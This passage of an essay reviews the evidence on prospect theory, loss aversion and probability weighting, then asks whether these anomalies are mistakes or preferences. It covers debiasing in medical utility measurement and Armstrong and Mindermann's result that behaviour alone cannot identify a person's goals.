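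A defender of expected utility can reply that someone who refuses the small bet now could accept it if she were richer. But she would have to change her mind quickly. If she kept refusing until she was just $10,500 richer, extra money would be nearly worthless to her by then. It seems unlikely that most people who refuse the bet today would accept it after a few good years of saving.

Loss aversion explains the refusal without the absurd implication. The value function has a kink at zero, where its slope changes abruptly, so even a small bet that straddles the reference point looks bad. With the 1992 parameters, she turns down the bet of $100 against $110, but she accepts an even chance of losing $1,000 once the possible gain exceeds about $2,740. (The parameters seem to overstate the gain she needs, since they imply about $274 for a risk of $100, whereas the students' median answer was $202.)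 When her wealth changes, the reference point changes too, and the kink stays at her current wealth. A single function of wealth could have a kink at her present wealth, but it would need another at next year's wealth to explain the same refusal then, and enough kinks of this size would make the function bend as sharply as in Rabin's argument.

Probability weighting offers a rival explanation that needs no reference point. If the better outcome of an even bet always gets a weight of 0.42 and the worse one 0.58, each dollar of possible loss requires about $1.38 of possible gain, which is enough to reject an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110. Tversky and Kahneman asked students to compare an even chance of losing $20 or winning $50 with an even chance of losing $50 or winning some larger sum. To make up for the extra $30 of loss, the students wanted to win $62 more. When $70 was added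 to every outcome, so that none was a loss, they wanted only $29 more to make up for the same $30 difference.

Weighting alone predicts about $41 in both cases, if value is roughly proportional to money over such small sums. Curvature over wealth could not explain the change either, since $70 is a tiny part of anyone's lifetime wealth. I find this comparison more convincing than the refusals, because the two cases differ only in whether the outcomes are losses.

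### How far the evidence supports it

The original experiments were small by current standards. In *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues (2020) put 17 of the 1979 problems to 4,098 people in 19 countries, adjusting the sums to local currencies and current values. Twelve of the 13 contrasts between problems that had supported the theory replicated in the combined data. The switch between the two problems with equal final wealth appeared in every country, and this time each participant answered both problems.

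Most effects were smaller than in 1979. The weakest was the reflection effect, in which people who are cautious about gains become risk-seeking when the same sums are losses. It replicated in 73 per cent of the tests across countries. In the common-ratio problems, most people in 1979 had chosen the riskier lottery once the chances of winning were scaled down, but the new participants split almost evenly. They were still much more cautious when the smaller prize was certain, so the effect still appeared as a shift in the share choosing the riskier lottery. It would not pass the stricter test that Echenique and Tserenjigmid prefer, which requires the majority to switch.

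Ruggeri and colleagues also calculate that prospect theory can account for 91 per cent of the choice patterns, against 44 per cent for expected utility. The comparison favours prospect theory because any pattern that fits expected utility also fits some version of prospect theory, so prospect theory could not have scored lower. The replication is strong evidence that the choices in the 1979 paper were not peculiar to their time or place, but weaker evidence for the particular curves that Tversky and Kahneman fitted to such choices.

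*Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) combined 607 estimates of the loss aversion coefficient from 150 articles. The mean was 1.955, with a 95 per cent probability that the true value lies between 1.820 and 2.102. This is a little below the figure of 2.25 that economists still often use, which was estimated from 25 students.

The narrow interval describes the average across studies, not the variation among people. The working paper's median estimate is 1.69, lower than the mean because a few very large estimates pull the mean up. In 85 cases, researchers reported both the mean and the median of their subjects' individual coefficients. The means averaged 3.47 and the medians 1.71, so a typical subject was far less loss-averse than the group's mean suggests.

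Estimates also depend on the method of analysis. An earlier study by Lukasz Walasek and colleagues fitted the same model to the raw data from 17 articles and found an average coefficient of only 1.31. Someone with that coefficient would still avoid many fair bets, but she would accept an even chance of winning $150 or losing $100, which a person with a coefficient of 2 would probably refuse. Loss aversion appears in most studies that set out to measure it, but its size remains uncertain.

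The other parameters vary even more. Imai, Nunnari and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities*, analysed 812 sets of estimates from 166 papers, covering 52,000 people in 69 countries. On average, as the theory predicts, the value function is concave for gains and convex for losses, and people respond too little to differences in probability. The average exponents are about 0.67 for gains and 0.71 for losses, so the curves bend more than those estimated in 1992.

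The shapes of the value and weighting functions are easier to predict than their exact parameters. Imai and colleagues put a probability of 99.2 per cent on a new study finding that people respond too little to probabilities, but they can't predict precisely how much. The study characteristics they recorded, including location, participants and whether the money was real, explained about half of the variation in the curvature of the value function but only about a fifth of the variation in the weighting function.

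The method of asking was the best single predictor. Some experimenters offer pairs of lotteries, while others show a lottery beside a list of sure sums and see where the person switches from one to the other. Lists of sure sums gave exponents about 0.25 higher than pairs did, and weighting functions that respond less to probability. Someone who treats probabilities correctly would value an even chance of $100 at $31 with an exponent of 0.6, and at $44 with an exponent of 0.85.

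Prospect theory doesn't allow for this because it assumes procedure invariance, which means that a measured preference does not depend on the method used to elicit it. People also violate this assumption when they choose one bet but put a higher price on another. Imai and colleagues warn that studies using different methods may differ in other ways as well, so their comparison doesn't prove that the method causes the difference. But they cite an experiment by Ranoua Bouchouicha and colleagues that presented identical choices in both formats and supports the view that it does. Other recent experiments suggest that people respond too little to probabilities partly because lotteries are complicated.

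If the method does cause the difference, knowing a person's reference point is not enough to recover her value function. Two experimenters using different methods could agree that she measures gains and losses from her present wealth, ask her about the same lotteries on the same afternoon, and still fit different curves to her answers.

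## Whether the anomalies are mistakes or preferences

If the same person's answers give different utility curves depending on how the questions are asked, at least one of the curves may reflect how she handles the questions rather than what she wants. The same doubt applies to the Allais choices and to loss aversion. If these patterns are mistakes, people might still have a consistent utility function. But if people still want to choose this way once they understand what they are doing, no expected utility function describes what they want.

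Economists often use "preference" for whatever a person regularly chooses, but the word can also mean what she would choose if she understood her options and made no mistakes. The response-time evidence from Alós-Ferrer and colleagues concerns only what people regularly choose, because someone who misjudges small probabilities in the same way every time would also pass their test.

### Lotteries without risk

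Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, looked for the patterns of prospect theory in a task without risk. He described sets of 100 boxes, for example 10 containing $25 and 90 containing nothing. In the lottery version, a person receives the contents of one random box. In the "mirror" version, she receives the total in all the boxes divided by 100, here $2.50 for certain. Anyone who values this mirror at more or less than $2.50 has made a mistake, whatever her attitude to risk.

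In the main experiment, 184 people recruited online completed 12 tasks in both versions, mostly by choosing between the boxes and each of a list of sure sums. Their valuations of both lotteries and mirrors followed the fourfold pattern. They overvalued mirrors with 10 or 25 full boxes and undervalued those with 75 or 90, and made the opposite errors when the boxes contained losses. On average, the pattern was 97 per cent as strong in mirrors as in lotteries.

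People also showed something like loss aversion with mirrors. If half the boxes contain a loss of $10 and half a gain of $14, the mirror pays a certain $2, so nobody should prefer getting nothing. But people typically wanted a gain well above $10 before they would accept, as they did with lotteries. By Oprea's measure, this effect was about 80 per cent as strong in mirrors as in lotteries.

People who deviated more in mirrors also tended to deviate more in lotteries, with a correlation of 0.62. If the patterns came from a taste about risk, we would expect people to show them in lotteries but not in mirrors, but only 14 per cent of them did. Those who decided quickly, or gave different answers when a task was repeated, showed stronger patterns in both versions.

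Oprea concluded that lotteries are hard to value and that people take shortcuts. The difficulty doesn't seem to be arithmetic, since using four boxes instead of 100 made little difference. Having people name a price instead of choosing from a list changed their valuations about four times as much as removing the risk did. Students playing for five times the stakes did better. Their fourfold pattern was smaller in both lotteries and mirrors (the riskless versions), and their loss aversion was 54 per cent as strong in mirrors as in lotteries.

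### Did people understand the mirrors?

Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu re-analysed Oprea's data in 2025 and argued that the experiment had confused participants. According to Simonsohn's account on the blog Data Colada, 75 per cent of participants got at least one comprehension question wrong. Among the rest, the median valuation of a mirror was its true value, while the median valuations of lotteries followed prospect theory. Many participants were also incoherent, for example valuing a 10 per cent chance of $25 more highly than a 90 per cent chance. The rate of incoherence was 21 per cent, against about 3 per cent in earlier studies.

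Careless answers can produce the fourfold pattern without any shared misjudgement of probability. Suppose eight people in ten value the mirror with 10 full boxes correctly, at $2.50, and the other two pick a sum between $0 and $25 at random. The random answers average $12.50, which raises the mean to $4.50. With 90 full boxes, the same behaviour lowers the mean from $22.50 to $20.50. The median stays at the true value in both cases. If the same two people also answer at random about lotteries, their errors will be correlated across the two versions.

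Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answered that the critics' result depends on using medians. Among people who made no comprehension errors, the means for mirrors still show every part of the pattern, and the correlation remains above 0.5. He had also designed the questions to teach, giving feedback after each wrong answer, and the error rate on mirrors fell by more than half from the first question to the last. He added that his argument depends on the correlation between people's errors in the two versions and doesn't require those errors to be equally large.

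The reply shows that some people who passed the questions still made errors with mirrors, but it doesn't show that a typical one did. Oprea points out that about three quarters of the errors were in the direction prospect theory predicts. This isn't strong evidence, because random answers aren't equally likely to be too high or too low. A sum picked at random between $0 and $25 would be too high for the 10 per cent mirror nine times in ten.

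Oprea accepts that careless answers may be part of the explanation and counts them among the shortcuts he set out to study. Researchers still dispute how far his results apply to earlier experiments. When people choose randomly between two options, the results move towards an even split, so random answers cannot explain why majorities chose opposite options in Kahneman and Tversky's two problems with equal final wealth.

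A later test also casts doubt on the method. *New Comment on Oprea (2024)* (Sohn, 2025) reports that 55 per cent of subjects valued 90 boxes of $25 less than 10 such boxes. This is far above the 21 per cent in the earlier re-analysis, but either rate is high enough to distort an average badly. Subjects who did not make this error valued mirrors much closer to their true worth.

Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, accepts that riskless tasks can produce these patterns but denies that this counts against prospect theory. Kahneman and Tversky based the theory on general principles of perception, such as our sensitivity to changes in brightness or temperature, and in 1979 they called its consequences "normatively unacceptable". Their account is supported if the same patterns appear without risk. Wakker traces much of the confusion to a footnote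 in which Oprea restricts "preference" to rankings relevant to a person's welfare.

Wakker is right about prospect theory as a description of behaviour, but here we need to know a person's welfare-relevant ranking. If Kahneman, Tversky, Oprea and Wakker all regard the patterns as irrational, none of them offers the patterns as evidence that people want to choose this way.

### Reminding people that there is no risk

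In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of riskless tasks so far, with more than 4,000 people. They studied the common-ratio effect and caution over small sums, but not the fourfold pattern or loss aversion. In a typical risky task, people chose between a sure sum and some chance of $30. The sure sum was a dollar more than the gamble's average payout in half the tasks and a dollar less in the other half, so someone who cared only about the average would take it half the time. In the riskless counterpart, both options paid a fixed amount, but people had to calculate at least one of the amounts.

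The table shows how often people chose the safe option, or its riskless counterpart, and how many percentage points this share fell when the experimenters scaled both probabilities down.

| Condition | Safe option, risky tasks | Safe option, riskless tasks | Common-ratio shift, risky tasks | Common-ratio shift, riskless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 76% | 64% | 17 | 14 |
| People first described each option's payoffs | 74% | 55% | 15 | 6 |
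| Oprea's format | 78% | 60% | 14 | 4 |
| Oprea's format, with a reminder that there was no risk | 76% | 53% | 10 | 2 |

In the first row, the results for the riskless tasks are much like those for the risky ones, as Oprea also found. Once people had to think about the payoffs or saw a reminder, the patterns nearly vanished from the riskless tasks but remained in the risky ones. In the last row, people still chose the smaller amount in 27 per cent of riskless tasks, but their errors no longer favoured the "safe" option much.

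In 12 per cent of riskless tasks, people's descriptions showed that they had mistaken an option for a risky one. They chose the "safe" option in 71 per cent of those tasks, compared with 53 per cent of the other riskless tasks. Much of the resemblance therefore seems to come from people who believed they were facing a lottery and chose accordingly.

Oprea suggests instead that people who make comprehension errors are inattentive and take the same shortcuts in every task. If so, attentive people should show weaker patterns in risky tasks as well. But Bernheim and colleagues found that people who made no comprehension errors took the safe option more often in risky tasks than the others did, 81 per cent of the time against 75 per cent. In Oprea's own data, however, people with more comprehension errors did show stronger patterns with lotteries.

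Experiments with simple choices between two options have also produced conflicting results. Oprea cites a study by Ferdinand Vieider in which people treated mirrors almost exactly as they treated lotteries, while Wu found large differences. On balance, the mirror experiments don't establish that caution over small sums or the common-ratio effect is a mistake, but they don't rule that out either, because someone can misjudge a lottery in ways that a riskless task wouldn't reveal.

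### Noisy perception

Some researchers explain the patterns by supposing that people perceive numbers imprecisely. A person who judges a distance in fog does well to move her estimate towards the distances she usually meets, because this reduces her average error. If she treats probabilities in the same way, her judgement of a probability p will on average be

kp + (1 − k)d,

where d is a typical or default probability and k, between 0 and 1, is larger the more precisely she perceives.

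Suppose k is 0.7 and d is 0.5. She then treats a 10 per cent chance as 22 per cent and a 90 per cent chance as 78 per cent. If all she wants is the highest average payout, she will value a 10 per cent chance of $25 at $5.50 instead of $2.50, and a 90 per cent chance at $19.50 instead of $22.50. Her valuations of losses will be wrong by the same amounts. These errors produce the fourfold pattern even though her utility is just the number of dollars she receives.

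Mel Win Khaw, Ziang Li and Michael Woodford apply this idea to sums of money. They assume that people perceive amounts by their ratios, so that $10 and $20 are as easy to tell apart as $100 and $200, and that noise makes these ratios seem smaller than they are. If a true ratio of 2 feels on average like 2^0.8, or about 1.74, then $20 seems less than twice as good as $10. A person will then usually take a certain $10 over an even chance of $20, and will accept the gamble only when the prize is at least about 2.4 times the certain sum. This ratio is the same however large the sums are, so the model avoids the absurd consequences that Rabin derived from the curvature of utility over wealth.

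Vieider's model likewise treats a choice as an inference from noisy impressions of the options. In 2023 Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber measured the imprecision by asking people how sure they were of their decisions. Those who were less sure responded less to changes in probability, as the formula implies when k is small.

These models would explain why one person can produce several curves. If she mostly encounters small probabilities, so that d is 0.2, she will value the same two chances of $25 at $3.25 and $17.25. An economist who fitted a weighting function in each setting would get two different functions, though what she wants has not changed.

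But the models assume that there is a stable preference underneath. A woman who really wants to weight every probability by 0.7p + 0.15 would give the same answers as the woman who perceives probabilities imprecisely with a default of 0.5. This is the problem Armstrong and Mindermann described, with perception as the planner. To tell the two women apart, we need evidence besides their valuations, such as whether the pattern weakens when they have more time or clearer information.

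### Being unsure what one prefers

People's confidence in their choices might be evidence of whether the anomalies are mistakes. When Bernheim and colleagues asked people to rate their confidence from 0 to 100, those who gave a rating below 50 had taken the safe option 43 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for the rest. The common-ratio effect was also reversed among the less confident choices. If low confidence indicates a mistake, these results unexpectedly imply that the mistake is taking the risk.

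Bernheim and colleagues doubt that a lack of confidence in a choice shows that the choice was a mistake. When they asked people to explain their lack of confidence, the top reason for half of the risky choices was not being sure what they would receive. Somebody can give that reason and still be happy to have taken the gamble.

In *A Note on “When Are Decisions Improvable?”*, Enke and Graeber (2026) repeated the survey with 206 people and got almost the same proportion. When they asked what this reason meant, people said in 74 per cent of cases that not knowing how much money they would get made them uncertain which option they preferred. They therefore suggest that many anomalies are sensible responses to imperfect information about one's own preferences, rather than mistakes or unusual tastes. A person who doesn't know how much she dislikes risk may fall back on a middling answer, and an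 adviser with the same information could do no better.

This seems a plausible account of how it feels to value a lottery, but it leaves open whether the person has a definite attitude to risk that she is uncertain about. She may have one that she would discover with enough thought. Or she may have to make up her mind for the first time when somebody asks, in which case she had no utility function before she answered.

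### Showing people their inconsistencies

A more direct approach is to show people that their choices conflict and see whether they change them. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave people Allais's choices and similar problems, showed them written arguments for and against the independence axiom, and let them choose again. Most of those who had violated the axiom violated it again, which suggests that they had not merely overlooked something.

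Nielsen and Rehbeck, whose experiment offered real money, got a different result. They presented subjects with six axioms, including transitivity and independence, as rules that could choose for them. If a subject adopted transitivity and chose A over B and B over C, the rule would choose A over C. On average, about 85 per cent of subjects adopted each axiom, and 60 per cent adopted all six, according to the paper's appendix. To check that people weren't just agreeing with everything, the researchers also offered the opposite of each axiom, such as a rule that would choose C over A. Only about 10 per cent adopted those.

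Subjects then chose between lotteries, and those who had adopted an axiom broke it about as often as those who had not. When the researchers pointed out a conflict, subjects could change their lottery choices, give up the axiom, do some of each or leave everything as it was.

| Response to a conflict | Share of violations |
|---|---|
| Changed the lottery choices to fit the axiom | 47% |
| Gave up the axiom | 13% |
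| Kept both the axiom and the conflicting choices | just over a third |

People who resolved a conflict were more than three times as likely to favor the axiom as their original choices. That supports treating many violations as mistakes, but in over a third of cases people saw the conflict and left it unresolved. They may not have cared enough to fix it, or they may have liked both the rule in the abstract and their choices in the particular case.

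The way researchers introduce an axiom may also matter. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) describes the methods in this research as partly "education" or "preaching". Slovic and Tversky gave participants both sides of the argument, whereas Nielsen and Rehbeck offered a simple rule before participants had seen which choices it would require. In a shorter online experiment on independence, Nielsen and Rehbeck found that people who did worse on a test of careful reasoning were more likely to revise their choices to fit the axiom. These people may have had more mistakes to correct, but they may also have been more willing to defer to a rule that looked authoritative.

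Violations of independence, like the traveller's cycle, can be repaired in more than one way, so even a sincere revision doesn't recover a utility function that already existed. Suppose a woman prefers a certain $2,400 to lottery A, and then prefers a 33 per cent chance of $2,500 to a 34 per cent chance of $2,400. She can satisfy independence by reversing either choice. If we set the utility of nothing at 0 and of $2,500 at 1, the utility of $2,400 is below about 0.97 if she reverses the first choice and above it if she reverses the second.

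Savage made the usual pair of choices when he first saw Allais's problem. On reflection he reversed the second, writing that he had "corrected an error". Someone who started with the same two choices could reverse the first instead, and neither the axiom nor her original choices would show that she had reversed the wrong one.

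## Recovering a utility function from biased choices

Savage could resolve his conflicting choices by thinking them over, but an unconscious patient can't. A doctor choosing her treatment has only her earlier survey answers, which may also conflict. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility*, proposed a way to derive a single utility function from such answers. They assume that the patient's true preferences follow expected utility and that prospect theory describes how her answers depart from them. The doctor can then correct for those departures to infer her utilities.

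### Correcting the answers

Suppose the patient has a chronic illness, and we want to measure the utility of living with it on a scale where death is 0 and full health is 1. In one standard survey method, she considers a treatment that restores full health with probability p and otherwise kills her. She then names the p at which she would be indifferent between the treatment and living with the illness. If she answers 0.9, the illness has a utility of 0.9 under expected utility theory, just as Bangkok had a utility of 0.75 in the ticket example.

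Another standard question fixes the gamble and asks which state of health, received for certain, would be equally good. The answers to the two questions should agree, but if an experimenter uses the 0.9 from the first question in the second, people usually name a state of health better than the illness they started with.

Prospect theory can explain this if the two questions lead people to use different reference points. In the first question the illness stays fixed, so the patient sees full health as a gain and death as a loss. In the second, people seem to use death as the reference point, so no outcome is a loss.

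Let U be the utility of the illness. Measured from the illness, the treatment offers a gain of 1 − U with probability p and a loss of U with probability 1 − p. Its value is therefore

U + w⁺(p)(1 − U) − 2.25w⁻(1 − p)U,

where w⁺ and w⁻ are the 1992 weighting functions for gains and losses, and 2.25 is the 1992 figure for loss aversion. The patient is indifferent, so this must equal U, the value of keeping the illness. The gain and loss terms then cancel, which gives

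U = w⁺(p) / (w⁺(p) + 2.25w⁻(1 − p)).

At p = 0.9, w⁺(0.9) is 0.712 and w⁻(0.1) is 0.170, so the utility of the illness falls from 0.9 to about 0.65. In the second question, death is the reference point, so the formula is U = w⁺(p).

| Probability of full health | Utility under expected utility | Corrected, first question | Corrected, second question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
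| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.71 |

The last row reproduces the disagreement. A patient whose illness has a utility of 0.65 answers 0.9 to the first question and names a state with a utility of 0.71 in reply to the second.

The correction can change what the doctor should do. Suppose an operation has an 80 per cent chance of restoring full health and a 20 per cent chance of killing the patient. She would refuse it, given her answer that she would accept at most a 10 per cent risk of death. But if her illness has a utility of 0.65, the operation has the higher expected utility, and the doctor should operate.

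In the 2001 experiment, the correction removed the discrepancy between the two questions, but a later test was less favourable. In *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement under Risk*, Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues (2005) put five kinds of question to 65 economics students in Murcia, covering two illnesses and three lengths of life. For each illness and length of life, they compared all ten pairs of methods. Under expected utility, between six and nine of the ten pairs differed significantly. The 1992 parameters reduced this only to between four and seven. Another set of parameters left between one and four, but the researchers had fitted it to the same answers to make the methods agree.

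One pair of answers shows how the correction can go wrong. For the milder illness, lasting 24 years, the median answer to the first question was 0.68. The students also found a 35 per cent chance of living with this illness about as good as a 17 per cent chance of full health, with death otherwise in both cases. Under expected utility, that gives the illness a utility of 0.17/0.35, or 0.49. The 1992 correction turns 0.68 into 0.40 and 0.49 into 0.70, so the second value becomes the higher one and the gap grows from 0.19 to 0.30.

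Without any correction, the two methods that compared one gamble with another gave similar utilities, which were lower than the utilities from questions involving a certain outcome. This supports the view that answers like the patient's 0.9 are too high, but it does not support any particular formula for reducing them.

### The inner rational agent

Even if a correction made every method agree, the agreed figure might not be the patient's true utility. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) argue in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* that such corrections treat a person as a consistent agent trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts her choices. The economist then tries to work out what the inner agent wants. But nothing we observe shows that this agent exists, and prospect theory predicts her choices equally well without assuming one.

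They also question the correction's assumption that probability weighting is an error. Survey questions state the probabilities, and a respondent who has just read that a chance is 1 per cent will repeat it correctly. She behaves as if she had misjudged the probability, but that doesn't show that she has. Supporters of noisy-perception models could reply that people can repeat a number correctly and still respond to it imprecisely. Some weighting would then be an error, but showing this would require evidence beyond the good fit of prospect theory.

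Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who argue that governments should nudge people towards better decisions, define a bad decision as one that a person would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues test this definition with the example of Joe, who chooses between cake and fruit in a cafeteria and takes whichever is at the front of the counter. Suppose Joe gains all these powers but his feelings stay the same. He now knows exactly how the cake would affect his health and how much he would enjoy it, but that may not settle which food is better overall. If it doesn't, he breaks no rule of reasoning by still taking whichever is at the front. He could invent a ranking to be consistent, but it would not be evidence of what the ordinary Joe wanted all along.

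Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. For example, paying more than necessary for identical energy is a mistake because the suppliers' prices rank the offers independently of anyone's judgement. Most of the anomalies have no such ranking. In a 1990 experiment, students who had just received a coffee mug valued it at a median of $7.12 when asked to sell it, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. The difference looks irrational, but it doesn't show which valuation is wrong.

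The philosopher Daniel Hausman defended a version of the approach in *On the Econ within* (2016). In his cafeteria example, Joe deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Hausman takes this as evidence that Joe's health and appearance matter more to him than sweets, so we can conclude that he prefers fruit without supposing that he has an inner agent. In their reply, *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden point out that regret also depends on the setting. Joe regrets the cake when he looks in the mirror, but if he had come to the cafeteria with too little money for cake, he might have regretted having to eat fruit. Asking Joe which of these is his true self doesn't help if his answer also depends on the setting.

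Hausman also suggested experiments that present the options without bias. His critics answer that people can rank two bets one way when choosing between them and the other way when pricing them, and neither method is obviously the biased one.

Another defence, *The Econ Within or the Econ Above*, distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. It argues that an account based on structural rationality does not need the inner agent. This answers the charge of bad psychology, but there is usually more than one way to make conflicting preferences fit together, as with the woman who made the Allais choices and could reverse either of them.

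Hausman's argument works best for people whose regrets are consistent. If Joe regretted the cake even while he was still in the cafeteria, it would be reasonable to call his choice a mistake. The critics have the stronger case when a person's regrets conflict.

### Consistency without true preferences

Even if the patient has no true preferences, the doctor still has to make a decision. Sugden (2022), in *Debiasing or regularisation?*, therefore distinguishes two interpretations of the 2001 method. As debiasing, it is meant to remove errors and uncover what the patient really wants, while as regularisation it is meant only to turn her answers into a consistent ranking that the doctor can use.

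To regularise, the doctor chooses a theory that describes the patient's answers, a theory that the final ranking must satisfy, and a rule for getting from one to the other. In the 2001 method, a version of prospect theory describes the answers, and the final ranking must satisfy expected utility theory. The rule keeps the utilities and sets loss aversion and the two weighting parameters to 1, which removes their effect. Consistency matters here because doctors and officials must justify their decisions to others, but Sugden argues that private citizens are entitled not to care whether their choices are consistent.

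Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker partly share this view. As Sugden reports, they attribute inconsistent answers to poor measurement rather than to irrational patients, and they would rather go back and interview the patient than use the formula. They also acknowledge that the existence of true preferences is controversial.

Regularisation doesn't give a unique utility function either. The doctor could fit expected utility directly to the raw answers or choose a different version of prospect theory. The 2001 version leaves out the curved value function of 1992. If we apply the 1992 exponent of 0.88 to the patient's gain and loss of utility, the estimated utility of her illness is 0.67 instead of 0.65. The difference is small in this case, but the patient's answer is no reason to prefer either figure.

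Sugden suggests that a good rule should leave a person's preferences alone if they already satisfy expected utility. The 2001 formula meets this condition only if the doctor knows the patient's own parameters. If the doctor uses the 1992 medians instead, a patient who has no loss aversion and treats probabilities correctly still has her 0.9 reduced to 0.65. So a doctor who operates at a 20 per cent risk of death can say that the decision followed a consistent rule, but not that the patient would have agreed on reflection. Appealing to the rule is more honest than claiming to know the patient's true preferences, but it is a weaker reason for exceeding the patient's stated limit.

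### Any goal fits some planner

The answer 0.9 could come from a consistent patient whose illness has a utility of 0.9 or from a loss-averse one whose illness has a utility of 0.65. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that the general problem is far worse, because any goal R fits any behaviour when combined with a suitable planner p. If π lists what a person would do in every situation, any pair with p(R) = π fits her behaviour perfectly.

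Suppose we see a woman choose cake over fruit. At least three explanations fit.

| Explanation | Reward for cake | Reward for fruit | Planner | What would be best for her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational cake-lover | 1 | 0 | picks the highest reward | cake |
| Perfectly anti-rational cake-hater | −1 | 0 | picks the lowest reward | fruit |
| No preference | 0 | 0 | always picks cake | either |

We can construct the same three explanations for any behaviour, however complicated. The first assigns a reward of 1 to whatever the person does in each situation and 0 to everything else. The second reverses the signs of those rewards and has the planner pick the lowest. The third makes every reward zero and builds the person's action in each situation into the planner. The person never makes a mistake under the first explanation and always makes one under the second, so we can't even tell from behaviour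 alone how often people make mistakes.

Asking her doesn't solve the problem, because what she says is part of her behaviour. If the cake-hater acts against her interests in everything, she will also tell us that she loves cake.

This ambiguity is different from the freedom to choose a unit and a zero. If we assign cake a utility of 5 and fruit a utility of 1, instead of 1 and 0, anyone trying to help the woman will still serve her cake. But the cake-lover and the cake-hater need opposite things, even though they behave identically on every menu.

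Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show how much harm this can do. A helper's regret is the difference between the best result she could have achieved for the person and the result she achieved. Whatever the helper does, her regret is at least half of the largest possible regret under some reward function that fits the person's behaviour. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, her largest possible regret is 2, when she serves a food worth −1 and the other is worth 1. She can limit her expected regret to 1 by tossing a coin, but no strategy guarantees less.

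Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem doesn't depend on the dispute over the inner rational agent. Infante and colleagues doubt that there is always a true preference to find, but the theorem implies that even if there is one, behaviour alone could not identify it.

### Why simplicity does not help

When several theories fit the same data, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it (its Kolmogorov complexity). One might expect the cake-hater's perverse planner to need a long program.

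Simplicity cannot distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite. Suppose a goal, combined with a planner that turns goals into actions, fits the person's behaviour. The opposite goal fits equally well if the planner is also reversed to treat every reward as its negative, because the two reversals cancel out. A program describing the reversed pair needs only a short extra instruction, so it is almost as simple as the original.

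The trivial explanations are close to the simplest possible. Any program that specifies a goal and a planner can also produce the behaviour by running the planner on the goal, so an explanation can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour. Each trivial explanation consists of that shortest program plus a short instruction, such as one to assign a value of 1 to whatever the program does.

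A realistic explanation is probably longer, because it must also specify which choices are mistakes and how serious they are. For example, it would have to state how much a person's social security number changes what she will pay for wine and for chocolate. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people disagree about what is rational, across cultures and within them, so a description of the behaviour can't contain the standard for judging it. That the realistic explanation is longer remains a conjecture, since a proof would need a precise definition of a realistic explanation. The argument about reversing both parts doesn't rely on this conjecture.

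These results do depend on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the true explanation takes a single character, but only if she already knew that explanation. Other measures of simplicity don't identify the true explanation either. Requiring a simple goal favors the person with no preference, whose goal is the simplest possible, and requiring a simple planner allows both the cake-lover and the cake-hater. Counting a program's running time as well as its length still doesn't rule out the trivial explanations.

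Simplicity normally helps because rival theories make different predictions about new cases. Here all the explanations predict the same behaviour in every case, so a simpler one cannot predict better.

### Estimating preferences and biases together

To choose between the explanations, we have to assume something about people's goals or planners that their behaviour can't establish. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption. The simplest is that people always choose what they want, which rules out the cake-hater explanation but also rules out every bias. A common alternative in machine learning is that people choose better options more often but make random errors. This works badly when errors are systematic. For example, we would infer that someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit wants to smoke.

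Kőszegi and Rabin, in work that Infante and colleagues discuss, look for mistaken beliefs in people's bets. If, after a run of heads, someone would rather win $10 on tails than on heads, Kőszegi and Rabin infer that she wrongly thinks tails is more likely. They must assume that $10 is worth the same to her whichever side comes up, which no bet can establish, as the example of the two travellers betting on Cardiff's weather showed.

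In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2016), Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman estimate preferences and specific biases at the same time. They allow for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of something d steps away by 1 + kd. A person who discounts hyperbolically may take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, yet prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. Only some people foresee such changes of mind and plan around them.

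In one of their examples, a woman is walking to a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. Suppose k is 1, and she starts three steps from the doughnuts and five from the café. She sets off for the café only if a sixth of its value is more than a quarter of the doughnuts' value, so the café must be worth more than 1.5 times as much to her as the doughnuts. At the shop door, the café is still two steps away, and she goes in only if the doughnuts are worth more than a third of the café's value. The café is therefore worth between 1.5 and 3 times as much to her as the doughnuts. If k is 0.5, the range is 1.4 to 2, so we can't estimate her preferences without also estimating her bias.

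Evans and colleagues use a computer to assign probabilities to many combinations of utilities, beliefs, discounting and random error. Each combination's probability depends on how well it predicts the observed walks and how plausible it was beforehand. For someone who has gone for doughnuts twice and to the café once, this method gives a 59 per cent probability that she prefers the café, whereas a model without discounting infers that she prefers doughnuts.

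That conclusion depends on several assumptions. Evans and colleagues had to list the possible biases in advance and decide how plausible each combination was. The 59 per cent rises if large random errors are given a lower prior probability. Their model allows behaviour to range from random choice to perfect maximisation, which excludes anyone who systematically picks what she likes least. It also treats a person's utilities before discounting as her true preferences. Someone who regards the attraction of nearby doughnuts as part of what she wants could accept every number in the model and still reject the conclusion.

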